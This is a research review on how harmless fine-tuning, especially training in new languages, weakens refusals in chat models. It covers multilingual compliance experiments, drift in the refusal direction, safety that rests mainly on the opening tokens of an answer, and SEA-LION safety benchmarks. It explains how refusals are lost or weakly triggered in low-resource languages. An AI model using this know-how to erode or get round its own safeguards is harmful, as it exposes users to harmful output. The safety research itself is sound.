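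A reply that is not a refusal may still do little harm. Fraser and colleagues measured how toxic a model's replies were when it complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's replies became more toxic on average. Llama complied with more requests, but the average toxicity of its replies hardly changed. In one case, Llama answered a request for insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and the automatic judge counted this as compliance.

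## Does it matter which language the harmless data is in?

The language of harmless training data affects how a model's refusals change, and in some small models the effect is large. But no language has been consistently better or worse to train in. In one case, training on Hindi examples made a model comply with more harmful prompts in English and fewer in Hindi.

### One dataset in nine languages

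The most direct evidence is the nine-language experiment by Hawkins and colleagues. They had a commercial model write 1,000 everyday English prompts and answers, modelled on the Dolly dataset, and translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six chat models on each of the nine datasets, using three random seeds and separate runs of one and three epochs. This produced 324 models. The six originals and 27 models from a side experiment on training settings bring the total to 357.

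Every dataset contains the same examples, so differences between the trained models should come from the language and not the subject matter. This is a strength because the choice of examples can greatly affect safety. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a random sample from a collection of safe-labelled examples in 12 languages, and the model then gave 794 harmful answers to the MultiJail prompts. When they used a filter to pick the least risky examples from the same collection, the model gave 83. They don't list the original model's count beside these figures, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety either version lost.

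To test safety, Hawkins and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful prompts on 44 topics. They gave every model the prompts in English and also in its training language, if that was different. Native speakers checked all the machine-translated prompts and rewrote the faulty ones. Software translated the replies into English, and a classifier labeled each one as complying with the prompt or not.

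These are the compliance rates before training and after one epoch, averaged over the three seeds, for the smallest model in each family:

| Model | Training language | English prompts | Prompts in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
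| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The Gemma rows include two languages that Hawkins and colleagues selected as worst cases. Training in Hindi had raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance most on English prompts, and training in Portuguese had raised it most on prompts in the training language. Still, the model became much more compliant after training in every language except Irish.

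By contrast, Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with harmful prompts fell after training in every language except Chinese. It had few refusals to lose, since it complied with 83.2% of the harmful English prompts before training. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its answers were getting worse in general, because it also answered fewer harmless prompts after training. Its 4.8% compliance rate in Hindi is therefore probably not a sign of safety.

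### Why a test in one language is not enough

The larger models changed less, but testing only in English can miss their loss of safety behavior. Gemma-3-4B complied with about as many harmful English prompts after English training as before, and generally with fewer after training in other languages. But after training in those other languages, its compliance rose sharply when the harmful prompts were in the training language. After Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the original model did.

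Testing only in the local language can also miss a loss of refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with more English prompts after fine-tuning, whichever of the nine languages it was trained in. When the researchers tested each version in its own training language, compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. A team that trained this model on Greek and tested it only in Greek would have missed the loss of refusals in English.

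A local deployer can't assume that its users will stick to one language. Lemofouet and colleagues, in their review, describe switching between languages as a normal way of communicating in African settings. A chatbot for such users needs to refuse harmful requests both in English and in the language its developers added, and these experiments don't support inferring that a model that refuses in one language will refuse in the other.

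### Is training in another language worse than training in English?

Hawkins and colleagues argue that training in other languages typically has a larger effect on safety than training in English. In two-thirds of their comparisons, compliance rose more when they trained and tested a model in another language than when they trained and tested it in English.

That count compares ratios, and the same increase in percentage points gives a larger ratio when the starting rate is lower. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with Hindi prompts rose from 16.6% to 42.0% after Hindi training, 2.5 times the original rate. Its compliance with English prompts rose from 30.2% to 65.5% after English training, 2.2 times the original rate. The English increase was larger in percentage points, at 35.3 compared with 25.4 for Hindi, so English training produced more additional harmful answers per hundred prompts.

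The training settings also affect which language appears to do the most damage. One such setting is a factor that scales the matrices LoRA trains. Hawkins and colleagues used a factor of 8 in the main experiments so that the models would adapt strongly to a small dataset, then repeated part of the work with a factor of 2. With the smaller factor, Gemma-3-1B's compliance with English prompts rose less, from 30.2% to 44.1% after English training, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. Portuguese training did more damage than English training with a factor of 8, but less with a factor of 2.

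The milder setting didn't always help. On Hindi prompts, the Hindi-trained Gemma complied 43.3% of the time, slightly more than the 42.0% at the stronger setting. Llama-3.2-1B's compliance with Hindi prompts fell from 23.0% to 13.7% after the stronger Hindi training but rose to 25.3% after the milder version. Milder English training barely changed Llama's compliance with English prompts, which went from 34.5% to 35.0%.

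A small test on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters also gives little support to a general rule that training in languages other than English does more damage. The test covered only English and Hindi, in the milder setting. Llama-3.1-8B complied with more harmful English prompts after training in either language, but the increase was greater after English training. The two Qwen models became less compliant.

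Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Averaging over three seeds reduces the variation between training runs but doesn't remove it, so the gap between Gemma's 72.0% after Portuguese training and 76.8% after Hindi training is only weak evidence that Hindi is worse. The rise from 30.2% to either figure is far too large to be due to chance.

Longer training made little difference to most of the English results. On prompts in the training language, compliance was often lower after three epochs than after one. After five epochs, it frequently reached zero, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to the models losing their abilities.

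### Did the models simply get better at the language?

Some of the rise in compliance outside English could reflect a better command of the language. Hawkins and colleagues tested general ability with TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a common multiple-choice knowledge test, and found no consistent link with compliance. Versions of Gemma-3-1B with higher test scores were also more compliant, but Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant as its scores fell. In most of the other models, compliance generally fell while scores held steady or rose.

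TinyMMLU is in English, so it can't show whether a model's Portuguese improved. A more direct measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next words of a text, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles in each language, only Irish training changed perplexity consistently, lowering it for Gemma and Qwen and raising it for Llama. Portuguese training had no consistent effect, yet Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful Portuguese prompts quadrupled. Lost refusals are therefore a more likely explanation than better Portuguese.

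It doesn't settle the matter, because predicting an encyclopaedia article is a different task from responding to a request. A thousand example conversations might improve a model's responses without much affecting how well it predicts articles.

Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English prompts more than doubled after Portuguese or Hindi training, while its willingness to answer harmless English prompts hardly changed. The increase in harmful compliance is therefore unlikely to come from better English or a general increase in willingness to answer.

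### Better-resourced languages changed more

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports that, without any further training, three chat models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Because refusals are already weaker in low-resource languages, one might expect training in those languages to do the most damage.

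Hawkins and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two of their small models. For each language, they divided the compliance rate after training by the rate before, then compared this ratio with the language's class on the scale from 0 to 5 by Joshi and colleagues. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that better-resourced languages always have higher ratios. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if there were no real link.

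| Model | Prompts in the training language | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.70 (p = 0.035) | 0.57 (p = 0.106) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 (p = 0.005) | 0.16 (p = 0.689) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.45 (p = 0.224) | 0.40 (p = 0.288) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.23 (p = 0.560) | −0.11 (p = 0.772) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 (p = 0.078) | 0.24 (p = 0.533) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 (p = 0.426) | 0.56 (p = 0.114) |

Only the first two correlations in the middle column pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With 12 correlations in the table, one or two could pass by chance. A standard correction, dividing 0.05 by 12, lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which Llama-3.2-1B narrowly misses and Gemma-3-1B misses by a wide margin. All six correlations in the middle column are positive, which is suggestive, but they aren't independent because they rest on the same nine datasets.

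Low starting rates can't easily explain the pattern, since they tend to inflate a ratio and compliance usually started lower outside English. Poor translation is a more serious problem. Native speakers graded 10% of the training examples in each language, and also checked 100 of the replies that software had translated back into English:

| Language | Class | Training examples fully accurate | Training examples inaccurate | Replies accurately translated back |
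|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 | 87% | 1% | 91% |
| Spanish | 5 | 72% | 1% | 92% |
| Portuguese | 4 | 86% | 1% | 94% |
| Hindi | 4 | 79% | 1% | 99% |
| Danish | 3 | 81% | 2% | 95% |
| Greek | 3 | 76% | 2% | 92% |
| Tagalog | 3 | 59% | 2% | 74% |
| Irish | 2 | 57% | 17% | 74% |

Irish is the only language below class 3, and its training data was by far the worst, with about one example in six wrong. With nine languages in the ranking, one unusual language at the bottom can shift the correlation considerably. Irish-trained models may have changed less because Irish has little text online, or because they learned little from such faulty examples. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Among the other languages, Hawkins and colleagues saw no clear connection between translation quality and the change in safety.

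Errors in translating the replies back add further uncertainty for Irish and Tagalog. They affect the rates both before and after training, so they may partly cancel out in a ratio. But if training also changed how garbled the replies were, the classifier could have recorded a false change in compliance or missed a real one.

Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't mean that low-resource languages are safe to train in. A small model may learn so little Irish from 1,000 examples that it still can't give a useful answer to a harmful prompt. Training on enough text to make the model fluent could cause a larger change in its safety behavior.

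### Languages with much less text

The nine languages are unlike those that many local teams work on. None is African, and all six models officially support all nine. A team adding Twi or Tajik may start with a model that barely handles the language, and may train it on millions of words of plain text before training it on conversations. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned only with LoRA, on only 1,000 examples, all of them translated. Translated examples keep the subjects and assumptions of the English originals, so they may affect a model differently from conversations that local people wrote.

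*Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) found that harmless fine-tuning in Newari, a language of Nepal with very little digital text, was followed by many unsafe answers. But the paper gives no safety results for the original model on the same prompts, so its figures don't show how many of those answers were due to the training. This is the only study that Lemofouet and colleagues cite in their review when they warn that harmless training in a new language can weaken safety.

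A newer study does compare models before and after training, and tests them in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. However, its training data was not ordinary harmless data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, took about 28,000 prompts on safety topics in ten languages, collected the replies of a relatively safe commercial model, and trained smaller models to imitate them. They hoped to make the smaller models safer. These are the shares of unsafe replies on MultiJail before and after:

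| Model | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.9% → 16.9% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.4% | 8.0% → 14.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.6% → 9.2% | 20.2% → 20.4% |

In Gemma and Qwen, the number of unsafe replies per hundred prompts rose more in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group, which is closer to what one would expect than the pattern in the nine-language experiment. Proportionally, though, Gemma's rise was larger in the high-resource group. The two studies also measure different things. Each model here was trained on all ten languages at once, so the results compare the languages of the test prompts, not those of the training data.

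This study also recorded invalid replies, meaning unnatural or irrelevant ones. Neither Swahili nor Javanese was in the training data. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's replies in Swahili were invalid. Afterwards it gave fewer invalid replies in both languages and correspondingly more unsafe ones. Llama-3-8B gave about half as many invalid replies in Javanese as before, but the replies that replaced them were mostly safe. Learning to answer coherently therefore doesn't always make a model more harmful, and the effect seems to depend on whether the model can also refuse in that language.

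A model's refusal rate before fine-tuning can be misleading. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B before training it, using 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a language with more than 200 million speakers. An automated judge classified every response as a refusal but rated 96.2% of them as low-quality text. The responses often didn't address the prompt at all. On harmless Hausa prompts, the model scored only about 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness.

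The researchers then trained it on safe replies to harmful prompts, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of harmless data. As with Llama in Yoruba, if the model later gave harmful answers in Hausa, it wouldn't necessarily have lost any refusals.

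## Why would learning a language weaken refusals?

Harmless language training can damage refusals that a model already has. It can also lead to more harmful answers without damaging anything, because the model now understands more of what people ask. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and several can hold for the same model:

| Explanation | What it predicts after language training |
|---|---|
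| Training shifts the internal features behind refusal | The further the features move, the more refusals the model loses |
| Safety training shaped mainly the first few words of an answer | Refusals weaken when new examples change how answers begin |
| Languages share refusal features, but some trigger them weakly | Refusals are weak before training, and improve if the model comes to process the language more as it does English |
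| The model understands requests it used to garble | Harmful answers rise in the new language as incoherent ones fall |

The explanation about opening words has the best experimental support, although the experiments were in English.

### Training shifts the features behind refusal

If refusals depend on a particular pattern in a model's hidden states, training on almost anything could disturb that pattern. Hawkins and colleagues measured the disturbance in their six small models. They used the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction and called the result the safety direction. At layer ℓ it is

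v_ℓ = mean hidden state on harmful prompts − mean hidden state on harmless prompts

and the drift is its change after training:

Δv_ℓ = v_ℓ (fine-tuned model) − v_ℓ (original model)

The researchers used 44 harmful prompts, one for each topic in SORRY-Bench, and 44 harmless ones. They took the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at a layer about four-fifths of the way through the network, where the fine-tuned models differed clearly from the originals. They reduced the drift to two dimensions, which kept 65–78% of the variation, and compared its length with the change in compliance on harmful English prompts.

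More drift did not mean more lost refusals. English training moved the safety direction furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to the original compliance rate. The relationship also differed between models:

| Models | Small drift | Larger drift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Largest rises in compliance | Refusals closer to the original level |
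| Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B | More refusals than the original | Compliance closer to the original level |
| Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B | No consistent relationship | No consistent relationship |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift leaves a model uncertain, and that when uncertain, Llama models tend to comply while the larger Gemma and Qwen models tend to refuse. They did not measure uncertainty separately, so this hypothesis fits the pattern but is untested.

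One reason for the poor match may be that the drift's length doesn't measure its direction. Suppose a model's safety direction is (4, 0) before training. If training changes it to (4, 3), the drift has length 3, but harmful prompts still shift the hidden state by 4 along the original direction. If training changes it to (2, 0), the drift has length 2, but that shift halves, so the smaller drift could do more harm.

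English training may also have produced the most drift partly because the researchers measured drift on English prompts. Portuguese training might show more drift on Portuguese prompts. Irish may also have distorted the trend, because its training data was faulty and it changed the models differently from the other languages.

Asif and Amiri used more specific measurements. They represent refusal by several directions at once and look for three kinds of damage: harmful prompts activate those directions less, the directions themselves rotate, and training updates push along them. For the last of these they calculate

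interference = length of the update along the refusal directions ÷ length of the whole update

An update of (3, 4), where only the first number lies along a refusal direction, has a length of 5, so its interference is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three kinds of damage grew as harmful answers became more common. However, the model in this analysis was trained on ten harmful examples, so the results show what happens when someone trains a model directly against its refusals. Training on Tajik school lessons might affect the same features much less, or differently.

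Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, also studied training on harmful data. They found that models which had almost stopped refusing could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts internally, so a model can lose its refusals while keeping the information it would need to refuse. They also found that protecting one set of layers did not reliably preserve refusals, so a single "safety layer" seems unlikely to explain the losses after language training.

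### Refusals may depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making the model less likely to start them. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer to 80% of requests and finishes 90% of those it starts, so it gives harmful answers to 72% of requests. If safety training cuts the share it starts to 1% and changes nothing else, the rate of harmful answers falls to 0.9%. If later training on harmless data raises the share it starts to 25%, the rate rises to 22.5%, although the model has learnt nothing new about harmful subjects.

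Real refusals have very uniform openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even base models mostly continued safely after a supplied refusal phrase. Llama's base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its answer began with one of five such phrases. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People rarely write a refusal and then give the instructions anyway, so a model can learn from ordinary text how to finish a refusal.

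Qi and colleagues also compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on harmful answers. The two models' probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less for later ones. The researchers attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers to dangerous requests refuse at once, so the model is never trained to stop halfway through a harmful answer.

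Two papers also argue mathematically that the training process itself favours early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they contribute more to the updates. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which the updates at late positions stay small from one training step to the next, leaving predictions there close to the base model's.

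If refusals depend on their opening words, keeping those words stable during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by reducing the influence of a training token once the model already gave it a higher probability than before. The token's weight in training is

w = 2σ(β × (log p_original − log p_new))

where σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strict the limit is. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has doubled a token's probability, its weight drops from 1 to 0.4 if it is the third token of the answer, but only to about 0.97 if it is the thirtieth. These are the shares of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on three harmless datasets:

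| Training data | Before | After ordinary training | After training with the opening held steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The model still learnt to summarise and to write queries almost as well as with ordinary training. It improved less in mathematics, reaching 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%, so part of the protection there may come from learning less overall. The large differences for the other two datasets are good evidence that changes to the opening words cause much of the loss of safety, at least in this model.

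Gemma's safety training is also concentrated in the first few tokens, but ordinary training on the same three datasets raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. Shallow refusals are apparently easy to lose, but training on new data doesn't always remove them. Whether a model loses them probably depends on how strongly the new examples train it to begin its answers differently.

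That would fit the earlier experiment by Fraser and colleagues, in which training a model on its own answers did much less damage than training it on the original answers. A model's own answers start with words it already tends to use. But nearly all the example conversations for a local-language chatbot go straight into a helpful answer, in words the model may seldom have used to start a reply.

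*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions and finds the largest differences in confidence on a small set of "safety tokens". A refusal in Hausa starts with different tokens from one in English, so English safety examples may have done little to make the Hausa tokens more likely. This would help explain why stock refusals have a very low probability in the four African languages that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* covers.

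Opening words cannot easily explain every multilingual result, though. If Portuguese examples mainly taught a model new Portuguese openings, refusals in Portuguese should weaken most. Gemma-3-4B behaved that way, but Llama-3.2-3B complied with more English prompts after training in any of the nine languages. A general habit of answering directly might carry over between languages. Testing this would require comparing probabilities token by token in both languages, before and after training.

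More recent work suggests that refusals do not have to be shallow, although *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallowness as a known feature of current models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that lowered the probability of unsafe text much further into the answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its effect was 2.7 times that of standard preference training, averaged across three models. Qi and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 with deeper safety training also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data.

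Even in ordinary chat models, the shallowness may be limited to the visible refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and examined the hidden states there. These states clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and continued to do so as the answer went on. They still contained information about the harm when the model's next words no longer reflected it.

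### Some languages trigger refusals less reliably

A model could use the same refusal features in every language and still refuse less in some, if prompts in those languages activate the features weakly. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* supports this for well-resourced languages. It found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across them, but that harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English.

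The measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each prompt, take a, the average distance to prompts of the same kind, and b, the average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

averaged over all prompts. It is near 1 when the two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese.

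Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a single model, Qwen2.5-14B. The classes in this table are those of Joshi and colleagues:

| Language | Class | Separation score | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% |
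| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% |

The refusal direction for Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer where Ivanova measured the English direction, but it was more similar at later layers. The Tajik direction was more similar at earlier layers. The model may therefore have a related signal for Bashkir and Tajik at layers where it has less effect on the answer.

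The compliance rates probably overstate the danger. Ivanova counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance, so the 92.0% rate for Tajik may include many useless replies. The prompts were machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

Separation between harmful and harmless prompts does not always predict refusal, so a team should not treat a good separation score as evidence that its model will refuse. Wang and colleagues found a higher score in Llama for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although Llama refused far less often in Yoruba. They explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a compact group, which raises the score even when the group lies close to the harmless prompts.

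*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* presents evidence that hidden states distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones even in low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto calculated one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its hidden state extended along that direction. They then measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one in the same language, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of their 23 languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance.

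However, the scores were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score passes 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Khmer, harmful prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about −1. The scores still separate the two groups, but the model refuses none of the harmful prompts because none passes 5. This is consistent with the results for the three models tested, which refused far fewer harmful prompts in low-resource languages and only 9.8% of harmless ones. Some failures remained even when the researchers raised the scores, so low scores are only part of the cause.

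A model may rank harmful and harmless prompts well without recognising harm, because the prompts in such tests also differ in topic and vocabulary. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.83–0.85 on the same kind of ranking test. Base models without safety training scored 0.91–0.94, close to the 0.95–0.98 of their safety-trained versions. Much of the separation could therefore come from learning what words mean during pretraining.

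Oppong and colleagues also tested Swahili and Amharic on a Llama and a Qwen model, but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They found that almost none of the English refusal signal remained, except for Swahili in Llama. Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams measured, because a small but consistent shift along the English direction gives a low retained component but a good ranking. That cannot explain Llama's result in Amharic, where the average shift was in the opposite direction. The teams also used different prompts and layers, and one used a direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages. Since Ivanova found that the best layer varies by language, testing one layer may miss a signal in another.

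Weak triggering explains low refusal rates before fine-tuning better than it explains losses afterwards. It could contribute to a loss if many prompts in a language only just trigger refusal, so that a slight shift during fine-tuning stops them from triggering it. The languages with the highest compliance before fine-tuning should then lose the most refusals. Hawkins and colleagues' results do not clearly show this, because compliance usually started lower outside English, even where it later rose sharply. The model may have failed to understand some prompts, which would have hidden how weak some of its refusals were.

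### The model may understand more requests

A model that garbles most requests in a language gives few harmful answers in it. As it learns the language, it can give more of them even if it also gets better at refusing. Let u be the share of harmful requests it understands and r the share of those that it refuses. If it answers the rest harmfully, and its replies to requests it doesn't understand do no harm, then

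harmful answers = u × (1 − r)

Here is an invented example:

| | Before language training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood (u) | 20% | 90% |
| Refused, of those understood (r) | 50% | 70% |
| Refusals, of all requests | 10% | 63% |
| Harmful answers, of all requests | 10% | 27% |
| Incoherent answers, of all requests | 80% | 10% |

Harmful answers rise from 10% to 27% even though the model refuses a larger share of the requests it understands. If that share had not increased, harmful answers would have reached 45%. To keep them at 10%, the model would have to refuse about 89% of the requests it understands. A team comparing only the 10% and the 27% would conclude that training had damaged the refusals, and might try to restore refusal behavior that the model never had.

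The rise in harmful answers is real for users under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is correct. A model that has lost its refusals may need a gentler training method, while one that has only learnt the language needs safety examples in that language.

The assumption that garbled requests lead to harmless replies is only roughly true. In the Nigerian study, Llama gave harmful replies to slightly more Yoruba prompts than the annotators thought it had understood. A model can recognize a few words of a request and write something harmful about them.

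The distillation study supports the comprehension account, since Qwen3-8B gave more unsafe replies in Swahili and Javanese as its invalid replies fell. But better comprehension can't explain why compliance also rose on English prompts, which the models already understood. Llama-3.2-3B even refused more harmless English prompts while complying with more harmful ones, the opposite of what a general improvement would produce.

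The results by language also fit this account poorly. If better comprehension were the cause, harmful answers should rise most in the languages a model knows worst, where comprehension has the most room to improve. In the nine-language experiment, compliance tended to rise more in the better-resourced languages, although 1,000 examples are a weak test of the effects of training on millions of words.

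Better comprehension should matter most in continued pretraining on that scale. If a team starts from a base model, the model has few refusals to lose, so the damage that the other accounts describe is less relevant, while its command of the language may improve a great deal. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* that this kind of training largely preserves a central part of the network that handles meaning, and mainly adapts the layers that connect it to the words of the new language. If so, a model could apply much of what it knows from English, including dangerous knowledge, to requests in the new language. Any refusal features it has might carry over in the same way, but the experiments concerned language ability and do not settle that.

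AfriqueQwen seems to have both uneven comprehension and weak refusals. Native speakers judged that it understood Hausa and Swahili better than Amharic and Twi, and in Twi it often copied the prompt or inserted Bible verses. But better comprehension of African languages cannot explain why it complies with harmful requests in English.

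## What do published safety tests of SEA-LION, Jais and Aya show?

Some versions of SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian family, give fewer unsafe answers than the chat model from the same upstream family, and others give more. SEA-LION provides the best evidence on the effects of regional adaptation because researchers have tested several versions alongside their upstream models. The evidence on Jais, an Arabic and English family, and Aya, a multilingual one, is more informative about the safety training their developers added than about any loss of safety behavior.

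What a comparison means depends on where the training started, because only a model that began as a finished chat model had many refusals to lose. The table shows where each model's refusals could have come from:

| Model | Starting point | Possible sources of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 chat model | Starting model, merging, later training |
| SEA-LION v3, 9 billion | Gemma 2 base model | Merging, later training |
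| SEA-LION v4.8, 30 billion | Nemotron 3 base model | Merging, later training |
| Jais, 13 billion | None (trained from scratch) | Later training |
| Jais adapted models | Llama 2 base models | Later training |
| Aya 101 | mT5, an older multilingual base model | Later training |

### How AI Singapore built SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two smaller models of version 3. Their continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% were in English and 20% were code.

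The Llama version is unusual because the team began this stage with a model that could already hold a conversation. The original Llama chat model scored 77.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise English instructions. Its score fell to about 59 after continued pretraining, judging from the score after the next stage and the gain the team reports for that stage. Training on 200 billion tokens of plain text may have weakened refusals too, but the team did not measure them at this point.

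The team says the Gemma version was trained from the base model, but later says both versions were trained from chat models. If the first description is right, the starting model had little refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove.

The team then instruction-tuned both versions on 16.8 million examples. About 9.5 million were mainly English examples on reasoning, mathematics and code. Another 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages, generated with two larger chat models from Google and Alibaba. The team then used preference training to make the models more helpful. It also merged upstream chat models back in to recover abilities that the earlier training had damaged. After these steps, the Llama version scored 80.4 on IFEval, higher than the original.

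None of these stages specifically targeted safety. Refusals could have returned through the merging or any refusals in the generated examples. The team compared its models with others on language tasks, instruction following, conversation and English reasoning, so these results don't show whether refusals recovered along with the other abilities.

### A benchmark for Southeast Asia

The broadest before-and-after comparison comes from Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. The benchmark covers English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and has three parts:

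- **General prompts.** The researchers took 600 prompts from three English safety benchmarks, translated them with Google's software and had native speakers edit every translation. In each language, 349 of the prompts are harmful and 251 are harmless.
- **Local prompts.** Native speakers chose topics from their own countries, such as festivals, foods, laws and public figures. For each topic they wrote a harmless prompt and a harmful one, in English and in their own language.
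- **Taboo prompts.** The researchers listed things that people should not do in each country, then generated requests for articles, instructions or misleading posts about them. Four annotators labelled each one safe, sensitive or harmful.

The local prompts cover harms that a translated English test would miss. One harmful Thai prompt asks for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival does not disturb flights. The taboo prompts are harder to label because people within a country disagree. For example, some Thai annotators might consider criticism of the royal family safe and others unsafe. Such cases are labeled "sensitive".

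The main purpose of the benchmark is to test guard models, but Tasawong and colleagues also gave the prompts to chat models, three times each. They report the safe-response rate, which is the share of replies that an automated judge considered safe. These are the rates for three upstream chat models and the SEA-LION versions from the same families:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-70B → SEA-LION v3 | Gemma-2-9B → SEA-LION v3 | Gemma-3-27B → SEA-LION v4 |
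|---|---|---|---|
| General, English | 90.9% → 96.3% | 95.9% → 94.1% | 94.8% → 95.3% |
| General, Southeast Asian languages | 83.6% → 94.2% | 91.8% → 90.1% | 95.2% → 94.3% |
| Taboo, English | 85.9% → 95.2% | 92.6% → 94.2% | 88.5% → 86.2% |
| Taboo, Southeast Asian languages | 83.0% → 90.8% | 76.4% → 83.8% | 88.8% → 87.4% |
| Local, English | 83.2% → 91.3% | 85.6% → 88.7% | 88.9% → 88.1% |
| Local, Southeast Asian languages | 70.9% → 80.9% | 72.1% → 81.3% | 84.7% → 83.8% |

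The version built on Llama is safer than the original on every kind of prompt. The version built on Gemma 2 is slightly less safe on general prompts and safer on cultural ones. The version built on Gemma 3 differs little from the original, but it is slightly less safe on all four cultural measures. The researchers state that SEA-LION models in general are safer than the originals in cultural scenarios, but this holds only for version 3.

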